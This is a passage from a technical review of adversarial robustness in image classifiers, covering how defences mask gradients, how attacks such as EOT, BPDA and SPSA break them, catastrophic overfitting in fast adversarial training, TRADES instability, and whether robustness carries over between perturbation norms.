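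Other defences make the gradient random. One of them resizes each ImageNet photograph to a random size and pads it with zeros at a random position before classifying it. A change that fools the model at one size and position may fail at the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to attack the average over the defence's random choices *t*:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

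The right-hand side is easy to estimate. At each step, the attacker draws several random versions of the defence, computes a gradient for each and averages them. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the random part about tenfold.

The resizing defence has about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its developers attacked it using a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". EOT only needs to draw a fresh sample of combinations at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

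Averaging can also help against a defence with no randomness if its loss is jagged. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-tested k-winners-take-all, a network whose loss fluctuates sharply between neighbouring inputs. They averaged across 2,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, took more steps and corrected a flaw in the attack program. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. The averaging smooths out the fluctuations, much as a gradient-free attack does when it compares points further apart.

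Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long computation before classifying an image. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps. Over 100 steps, the product is about 0.00003 if each slope is 0.9 and about 14,000 if each is 1.1. PixelDefend has this problem. It uses a generative model, trained to estimate how probable an image is, to adjust the pixels and make the image look more like the training data.

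One answer is reparameterisation, which restricts the search to images that the defence would leave unchanged. If *g* is the defence's long computation, the attacker finds a differentiable function *h* for which *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), then searches over *z* instead of *x*. The attacker can then skip *g* and use the gradient of *f*(*h*(*z*)). Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that its image generator can produce, so an attacker can search among the generator's own images. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples there. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have left them unchanged, but the actual version finds the closest image only approximately, so it altered them and the attack failed.

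### Two studies from 2018

Athalye and colleagues used these repairs to attack all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. They kept each attack within the perturbation set specified in that defence's paper.

| Defence | Images | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
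| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | shattered, some also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
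| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" concluded that seven of the nine defences it examined relied on obfuscated gradients, and counted six of those as completely broken. The seventh, Defense-GAN, was partially broken by a BPDA attack that succeeded on 45% of images. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up. One of them, cascade adversarial training, had 15% accuracy under attack. That is low, especially for a perturbation radius of only 0.015, but its developers had claimed no more than 16%.

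These attacks all used gradients, but Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year with a mixture of methods. They chose defences whose original tests seemed unlikely to find adversarial examples even if any existed, then attacked each one with a method that suited it. They ran SPSA on the whole PixelDefend system, since SPSA needs no backpropagation through the long clean-up. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 10%, close to the 9% under BPDA. SPSA also cut the accuracy of a model protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0% on ImageNet.

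Two of their other targets did not need a gradient-free attack. For random resizing, they averaged gradients over the random choices and reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1%. Ordinary PGD broke the guided denoiser, which cleans images with a second network. Its gradients were usable, but its developers' "white-box" test had used only transferred adversarial examples.

Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to check whether training had masked its gradients in a subtler way. The model kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They call this evidence "far from conclusive", but a model with informative gradients should produce results like these.

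When a gradient-free attack succeeds, it shows that the earlier gradient-based search missed adversarial examples. But the two studies make it hard to treat that success as proof that gradients are useless against the defence. Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks were equally effective against PixelDefend.

### Masking without a defence

Computer arithmetic can mask gradients even in an ordinary model. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, with no added defence, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. When they ran PGD on a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images of that kind.

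The cause was the rounding problem that affects cross-entropy when a model is very confident. For one image of a mark, the network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision, and the computer rounded both the probability and the gradient to zero. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient stayed nonzero.

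The table shows the accuracy of two versions of the network under Auto-PGD, first with cross-entropy loss and then with a loss based on the difference between the two logits. The second version's training data also included ambiguous marks.

| ResNet-20 trained on | Loss used in the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
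| Clear bubbles only | logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results make no sense at the largest perturbation sizes, where the attacker can replace the image entirely. But the first network still scored 100% at 8/255 under the better attack, so a robustness score that gradient masking makes untrustworthy may still be correct.

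Changing the loss is enough to fix this kind of failure. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the rounding error to the gap between the two largest logits, and divide all the logits by a multiple of that gap before computing cross-entropy. Scaling the gap to 1 changes the ballot network's probabilities from 1 and 0 to about 0.73 and 0.27, which gives a usable slope. They found that their best version of this loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

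No loss function works reliably on every model. Pintor and colleagues tested a detector whose scores were often nearly equal, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. Auto-PGD reduced the detector's accuracy to 20% with the DLR loss and to 2% with cross-entropy.

### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. Each would be impossible, or at least very surprising, if the gradient-based attack were searching properly.

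- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck. In the original tests of SABRE, accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left 80%.
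- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes fails on some images. It could turn any image into any other, so it should always succeed. Carlini points out that SABRE's reported accuracy was about 93% at a shift of 0.5, which is enough to make every image uniform grey.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points. A search with a useful slope should beat blind guessing, especially with thousands of inputs.
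- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate. A larger ball contains all the adversarial examples in the smaller one and usually many more. The second ballot network's accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the limit grew.

These signs can also come from mistakes in how the attack is coded or run. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD programs in four popular libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. They also re-tested a defence whose developers had used only ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell from 48% to 0%, so the original attack had failed because it used too few steps, not because the gradients were faulty.

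A more serious limitation is that a flawed evaluation may show few of the signs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 defence called Feature Scatter. Accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA. FGSM was weaker than PGD, as expected, and PGD with no perturbation limit succeeded on every image. Yet accuracy fell to 39% under AutoAttack, a standard suite that includes Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack. The only clue was the size of the drop when the limit was doubled to 16/255. Accuracy under PGD fell by just 6 points, while most of the other published defences lost 25 points or more. Gomes calls the checklist crude for this reason and proposes graded measures instead, such as how closely the direction of the first gradient step matches the final result of PGD.

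Comparing black-box and white-box attacks is especially unreliable when the black-box attack is weak. Pintor and colleagues criticise RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, on this point. It flags a model if the black-box Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks, so a model that resists both gets no flag, even if adversarial examples exist that neither found. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against gradient masking on the grounds that transferred adversarial examples had no effect while white-box attacks did. It tried no query-based attacks, so the comparison would have missed any weakness that only they could find.

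A sign can also depend on how the evaluator runs the attack. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on six published defences, and it failed on at least two of ten images for each. One of the six was a CIFAR-10 model trained with extra unlabelled photographs. When Gomes ran PGD without a limit on the same defence, the attack succeeded on every image. The failures in the first test may therefore be due more to the attack's settings than to the model.

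Evaluators now often inspect the gradients. *DRIFT* (2025) checks that they are neither tiny nor huge, and compares them with slopes measured by nudging the input in random directions. The two agreed closely. But each nudge had a total length of at most 0.01 across about 150,000 values, so a typical value moved by less than a hundredth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Such a test can show that a gradient is correct at one point, but not that following it leads to an adversarial example. In the toy case, the gradient and the measured slope at 0.42 would agree perfectly because both would be zero. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses a more revealing check on a defence that compresses images. It replaces the defence's gradient with random noise. The results were about the same, which suggests that the real gradient had not helped the attack.

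All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. For each test image, their procedure is as follows:

1. Sample random points well inside the allowed ball and a few on its edge.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to give the inner points one label and the edge points another. Every edge point is now an adversarial example.
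3. Run the original attack on this altered model and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
4. Try a similar number of random points, to check that the task is not too easy.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. The original attacks failed for 11 of 13 published defences. In one case, the attack found adversarial examples for only 4% of images. The evaluators had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With those statistics held fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack succeeded on every image in the test, and the estimate of the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.

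Both of the evaluations that passed were flawed too. In one, random points alone succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. On images that the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not detect the evaluators' error because its altered models classify every starting image correctly.

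## Can adversarial training itself produce false robustness?

Adversarial training runs an attack at every step, and that attack can miss adversarial examples just as an evaluator's can. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, training therefore minimises a surrogate risk, the average loss under the changes its own attack finds. Training can lower this risk by removing adversarial examples or by reshaping the loss around each image so that the attack no longer finds them. Reshaping the loss increases the model's obscurity to the training attack but can leave the true risk unchanged.

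### Training against a single step

Training on PGD is slow because the attack takes several steps per image, whereas FGSM takes only one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on various one-step attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
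|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

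The networks that ended at 0% had been fairly robust earlier in training and lost that robustness suddenly. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, but a developer who tested only with FGSM, the training attack, would have seen accuracy jump from 43.5% to 86.7%.

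A toy example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose an attacker may raise one input value by up to 8 units, and the loss after a rise of δ is 0.1 + δ(8 − δ)/8. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM jumps straight to δ = 8, where the loss is 0.1 again. The loss is highest at δ = 4, where it is 2.1, and PGD gets there in two steps of 2. Collapsed networks behave somewhat like this. Wong and colleagues found that PGD's changes to individual pixels tended to be near the limit for a robust network, but further inside it for a collapsed one.

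FGSM treats the loss as linear within the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how accurate this approximation is by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. This cosine dropped sharply at the moment of collapse.

Their explanation also accounts for the benefit of random starting points. Wong and colleagues had suggested that these helped by exposing the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every change found by PGD to a corner of the ball, where each pixel shifts by the full amount. Training on these less varied changes gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety made no difference. But a random start does shorten the average change, and the gradient is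 a better guide over short distances. Cutting the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. Neither method removes the problem, and training with random starts worked up to a radius of 9/255 but gave 0% at 10/255.

GradAlign, which penalizes gradients that disagree within the ball during training, prevented the collapse in their tests. But *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, still describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle. The problem isn't limited to FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure after training on a one-step version of DeepFool. The outcome can also depend on the random seed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one FGSM recipe collapsed on one of three seeds and reached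 49.3% under AutoAttack on the other two. Starting from a pretrained model seems to help. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that FGSM fine-tuning of a pretrained image model stayed stable up to 12/255, whereas training from scratch on the same images collapsed at 8/255.

### Does training reward the collapse?

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 updates during FGSM training. Within one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Wong and colleagues recommended stopping training when accuracy under a five-step PGD attack suddenly drops, but Pan's result suggests that such a check can fail if the attack has too few steps.

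Pan also tested whether the collapsed weights had a lower training loss. A running average of the weights stayed robust during the collapse, so Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and measured the loss along the way. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end, but robustness fell by 69 to 77%. Pan concludes that the network drifts into the collapse because the training loss hardly changes in that direction and so doesn't prevent it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a planted trigger.

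Pan's evidence for drift is good but not conclusive. The training labels put only about 60% of the weight on the correct class, so even a perfect network would have a loss of about 1.5, compared with 2.3 for one that guessed evenly among the ten classes. A 7.5% change in loss is roughly a sixth of the range between them. Pan also found that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too, which is hard to explain by random movement alone.

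Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. This works only if the average is still robust, so Pan combined it with a different single-step training method. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, while none of the four with it did, and those four averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan acknowledges that four successes are still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One of the collapsed runs also would not have triggered the reset, because its validation accuracy under ten-step PGD remained at 59% even though its test accuracy under AutoAttack was below 8%.

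### An unstable form of multi-step training

In most of these cases a longer gradient-based attack is enough to reveal the collapse. Training against a multi-step attack is much safer, but it can also produce models that only a gradient-free attack exposes. The best-documented example is TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training from 2019, which minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

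The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities differ between the original and altered images, and is zero when the probabilities are identical. The attack used in training alters the image to make the two outputs differ, without using the correct label. A larger β gives more weight to robustness and less to ordinary accuracy.

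Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a ten-step attack and a radius of 8/255. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds gave these accuracies:

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 23.9% | 19.2% |
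| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack (the last four combined) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable run does better than the regular run on every count when tested with ten-step PGD, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. A better gradient-based attack would have revealed part of the problem, since Auto-PGD lowered the unstable run's accuracy from 28.7% to 18.9%. But Square Attack, which is gradient-free, broke many images that each gradient-based attack missed, even though it was the weakest of the four attacks on the regular run.

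Li and colleagues then trained ten networks at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack. The batch size is the number of images used in each weight update, and the learning rate sets the size of the update.

| Batch size | Learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
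| 128 | 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Low β, small batches and high learning rates all made instability more likely. The number of classes also seems to matter. With a batch size of 256, 1 of 18 runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, compared with 5 of 9 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Lowering the learning rate during training, as developers normally do, removed the instability at β = 3, but all three runs at β = 1 remained unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

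Li and colleagues found few unstable TRADES runs at β = 6, even on CIFAR-100. The TRADES developers recommend this value for CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, also uses it. Croce and Hein tested the developers' released CIFAR-10 model and found no sign of gradient masking. The model kept 53.1% accuracy under the best gradient-based attack and 59.4% under the gradient-free Square Attack. The risk of false robustness is greater for anyone who lowers β to improve accuracy on clean images and then picks the model with the best PGD score, because this favours unstable runs.

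The label-free attack used in training appears to be the cause. When instability began, the attack sometimes raised the network's accuracy on training images instead of lowering it. Li and colleagues replaced this attack with ordinary PGD, which pushes the image away from its correct label, and left the rest of the TRADES loss unchanged. The instability almost disappeared, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 3 points.

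### Detecting and repairing the instability

To see when a run became unstable, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

Here *x* is the original image, *xᵏ* is the point PGD reaches after *k* steps, and ℓ is the loss that PGD is meant to raise. The angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the results added. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the ball if the slope at *xᵏ* stayed the same throughout.

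Suppose an attacker can shift two input values by up to 0.1 each, and PGD has raised both by 0.1. The gradient there is 3 for the first value and −1 for the second. The first value is already as high as it can go. The second should have been lowered by 0.1 instead, and that change of 0.2 would add 0.2 to the loss, so FOSC is 0.2. If PGD had fully converged, FOSC would be 0.

In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 of 200, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The loss around an image also looked much more jagged for unstable networks than for regular ones. Some runs recovered without help. In one, FOSC fell back almost to zero at epoch 142 and training accuracy dipped slightly, possibly because a difficult batch had pushed the weights out of the jagged region.

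The proposed remedy imitates this recovery:

1. At the end of each epoch, compute FOSC on the validation images.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, add random Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With a batch size of 256, that is about 5% of the epoch.
3. Never select a model from an epoch in which FOSC was above the threshold.

On the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as the 20.1% for regular runs. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 points to 4.5. These averages do not separate the effect of the noise from that of refusing to select bad epochs, though FOSC did return to normal after the noise in the run they plotted. They tested the remedy at only one setting. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists it as a way to reduce masking but reports no independent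 test of it. Adversarial weight perturbation, a more established method for smoothing the loss, instead raised the number of unstable runs from seven in ten to ten in ten at β = 3 with a batch size of 256.

FOSC can also be misleading because it is zero whenever the gradient at *xᵏ* is zero, however many adversarial examples there are. The rounding classifier described earlier would get a perfect score. Other measurements of the search also have limits. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on networks trained to classify small pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. Such measurements can reveal a broken search, but they can't show how robust a network is.

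### Thresholds that hide the gradient on MNIST

On MNIST, adversarial training can produce gradients of exactly the kind that FOSC misses. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked at the first layer of a network trained with PGD to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Nearly all the filters had very small weights. The three exceptions each computed either

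$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha(x-0.3)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha(x-0.7)\big)$$

for a pixel value *x* and a positive constant α. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With α = 0.6, for example, the filter with the 0.3 threshold gives 0 for every pixel value up to 0.3, and 0.42 for a fully white pixel.

Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0. An attacker who can raise each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push any of them past the threshold, so the attack does not change these filters' output. This robustness is real within the ℓ∞ ball. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 2 can push four black pixels past the threshold by turning them fully white, and one with an ℓ1 limit of 10 can do this to ten. But the filter's slope at a black pixel is zero, so PGD has almost no information about which pixels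 to change. Label-only attacks such as Boundary Attack succeed without using the slope.

Tramèr and Boneh tested several networks on 1,000 images. The table shows the networks' accuracy against ℓ2 changes. In the last column, an image counts as broken if any of three attacks succeeded on it, including the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network trained against | PGD | Boundary Attack | All three attacks |
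|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes only | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 changes only | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2, using the worst for each image | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2, using all three for each image | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.3% |

The 14% in the first row is not a failure of the training, since that network was trained only for ℓ∞ changes. But an evaluator who used only PGD would have concluded that its robustness carried over to ℓ2. The last two rows are more troubling because those networks were trained for ℓ2 changes as well, yet they had learned the same threshold filters, and PGD missed many ℓ2 adversarial examples. Against all attacks under all three distance measures combined, they kept 52.4% and 49.9% accuracy. Masking only partly explains these low figures, because resisting several kinds of change at once is also harder.

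In the first two rows, the network with thresholds scored higher under ℓ2 PGD than the network trained against ℓ2 PGD, and it also had a lower training loss against that attack. Training against ℓ2 changes alone still produced a network with real robustness and a worse score. So training does not always lead to gradient masking, even when masking would give a lower loss. Adding ℓ∞ changes to the training was enough to move the network towards thresholds.

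The mechanism depends on the black backgrounds of MNIST images. Tramèr and Boneh also trained CIFAR-10 networks against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. One network kept 63% accuracy under gradient-based ℓ1 attacks and 83% under a label-only one, so the gradient-based attacks were stronger, as is usual. For MNIST, they suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using defences with formal proofs, but both would take a lot of computation.

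### How well multi-step training usually holds

Most PGD-trained networks show little sign of gradient masking within the perturbation set used in training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the standard example, kept 44.3% accuracy under the best gradient-based attack and 53.1% under Square Attack. If masking had concealed many adversarial examples from the gradient-based attacks, combining all the attacks should have lowered accuracy well below 44.3%. Croce and Hein found that the full suite lowered it only to 44.0%, with the other attacks breaking just 0.24% more of the images.

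The same pattern holds across most of their CIFAR-10 results. They tested 28 models defended against ℓ∞ changes, many of them adversarially trained. Square Attack did better than every gradient-based attack on only one of these, k-winners-take-all, the network with a jagged loss. Square Attack had just 5,000 queries per image, which is modest for a robust model. Still, the same suite exposed the unstable TRADES runs, so masking as severe as in those runs would probably have shown up.

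Networks trained with single-step attacks can also pass this test if they have not collapsed. Croce and Hein measured the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' fast CIFAR-10 model at 43.2% under the strongest gradient-based attack and 53.3% under Square Attack, which is gradient-free. On Pan's models that had not collapsed, adding FAB and Square Attack to the two versions of Auto-PGD changed the result by at most 0.02 points.

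MNIST is an exception even within the ℓ∞ ball. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for Auto-PGD. Tramèr and Boneh describe the loss inside that ball as smooth but flat, which may explain why gradient-based attacks work there but miss a few adversarial examples. The 2-point difference is small compared with the 64-point gap between PGD and Boundary Attack under ℓ2.

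All this evidence comes from failed attacks, except for one set of results that covers every possible attack. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks for a radius of 0.3, one with FGSM from random starting points and one with PGD. They then used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to check whether each image had any adversarial example within a radius of 0.1. The FGSM-trained network had 97.5% accuracy under PGD and a proven robust accuracy of 96.8%. For the PGD-trained network, the figures were 97.7% and 96.7%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at most about 1% of images. The calculation was too large to finish at the full radius of 0.3 or for networks trained on larger datasets, so the CIFAR-10 models have no comparable check.

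## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

In most tests, robustness to one kind of change carries over only partly to others, and sometimes hardly at all. Even a proof that a network resists every change in one perturbation set does not rule out adversarial examples outside that set.

An adversarially trained model can fail in two ways. In a search failure, the attacks used to train or test the model miss adversarial examples inside the perturbation set used in training. Gradient masking causes such failures. In a coverage failure, the attacker makes a change outside that set, such as paraphrasing a request to a language model trained only against nonsense suffixes. An evaluator can usually tell the two apart by checking whether the successful adversarial example lies inside the set.

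A repaired gradient, a better loss function or a gradient-free attack can correct a failure of search, but none of these helps with a failure of coverage if the attack still searches only the old set of changes. For a failure of coverage, the developer has to either train on the new changes as well or narrow the claim of robustness.

### A model in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

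Tramèr and Boneh analysed a simple classification task in which resisting ℓ∞ changes rules out resisting ℓ1 changes. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* + 1 input values:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

The input *x*₀ is a strong feature because it usually equals the label. Each of the other inputs is weak, since it is mostly noise with an average of only η or −η, but thousands of them together identify the label well.

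Suppose *p*₀ is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.02. One classifier outputs the sign of *x*₀, and another outputs the sign of the sum of the weak inputs. When the label is +1, that sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so it is positive 97.7% of the time.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.04 | ℓ1 changes of up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the strong input | 95% | 95% | 0% |
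| the sum of the weak inputs | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak input by 0.04, which moves their average sum from 200 to −200, but it can only lower the strong input from 1 to 0.96. The ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget of 2 to move the strong input from 1 to −1. Using it on the weak inputs instead would lower their sum by only 2.

Gradients work here because both classifiers take the sign of a linear score, whose gradient is the same everywhere. One gradient step finds each successful attack. The 0% and the 2.3% occur because the developer prepared only for the other kind of change.

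Tramèr and Boneh state in Theorem 1 that, in this setting, any classifier's adversarial error rates under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and ℓ1 changes of up to 2 average at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers +1 also averages 1/2.

The two attackers can make examples with opposite labels look alike. If the label is +1, the ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak inputs to point to −1, while the strong input still usually points to +1. If the label is −1, the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong input so that it usually points to +1, while the weak inputs still point to −1. The resulting inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so no classifier can tell which label is correct.

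This conflict depends on the sizes of the changes. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 instead of 0.04, the sum of the weak inputs would still average 100 under attack. The second classifier would then be right about 84% of the time against ℓ∞ changes and 97.6% against ℓ1 changes.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of an image. The attacker can move the strong input to one of *N* positions, hiding it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores all those positions relies on weak inputs, which ℓ∞ changes can reverse. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√*N*.

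These theorems show that a conflict between two kinds of robustness can be unavoidable, but they don't prove this for photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is much simpler than real data. People can usually recognise a photograph after either kind of small change, which suggests that a classifier could resist both. Only experiments can show how large the conflict is for real images and current networks.

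### Training on several kinds of change

The simplest remedy for a failure of coverage is to run several attacks during training. If *Aᵢ* is the attack for the *i*th kind of change, Tramèr and Boneh's "max" and "avg" methods use these losses for each image:

$$\text{max:}\ \ \max_i L\big(f(A_i(x)),y\big)\qquad\qquad \text{avg:}\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(A_i(x)),y\big)$$

If an image has a loss of 0.2 under the ℓ∞ attack and 2.0 under the ℓ1 attack, "max" trains only on the ℓ1 version, whereas "avg" trains on both with equal weight. The "max" method is the usual min-max formula applied to the union of the separate perturbation sets. Both methods run every attack on every image, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

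Training against each new kind of change also requires an attack that searches it well. The standard ℓ1 version of PGD alters only one input value per step, which is too slow for training. Tramèr and Boneh wrote a replacement that alters the values with the largest gradients all at once.

The CIFAR-10 networks were trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to about 7.8. The middle column of the table shows accuracy when the attacker can choose the more harmful kind of change for each image.

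| Network trained against | Worst of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Average of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| both, "avg" | 59.4% | 62.5% |
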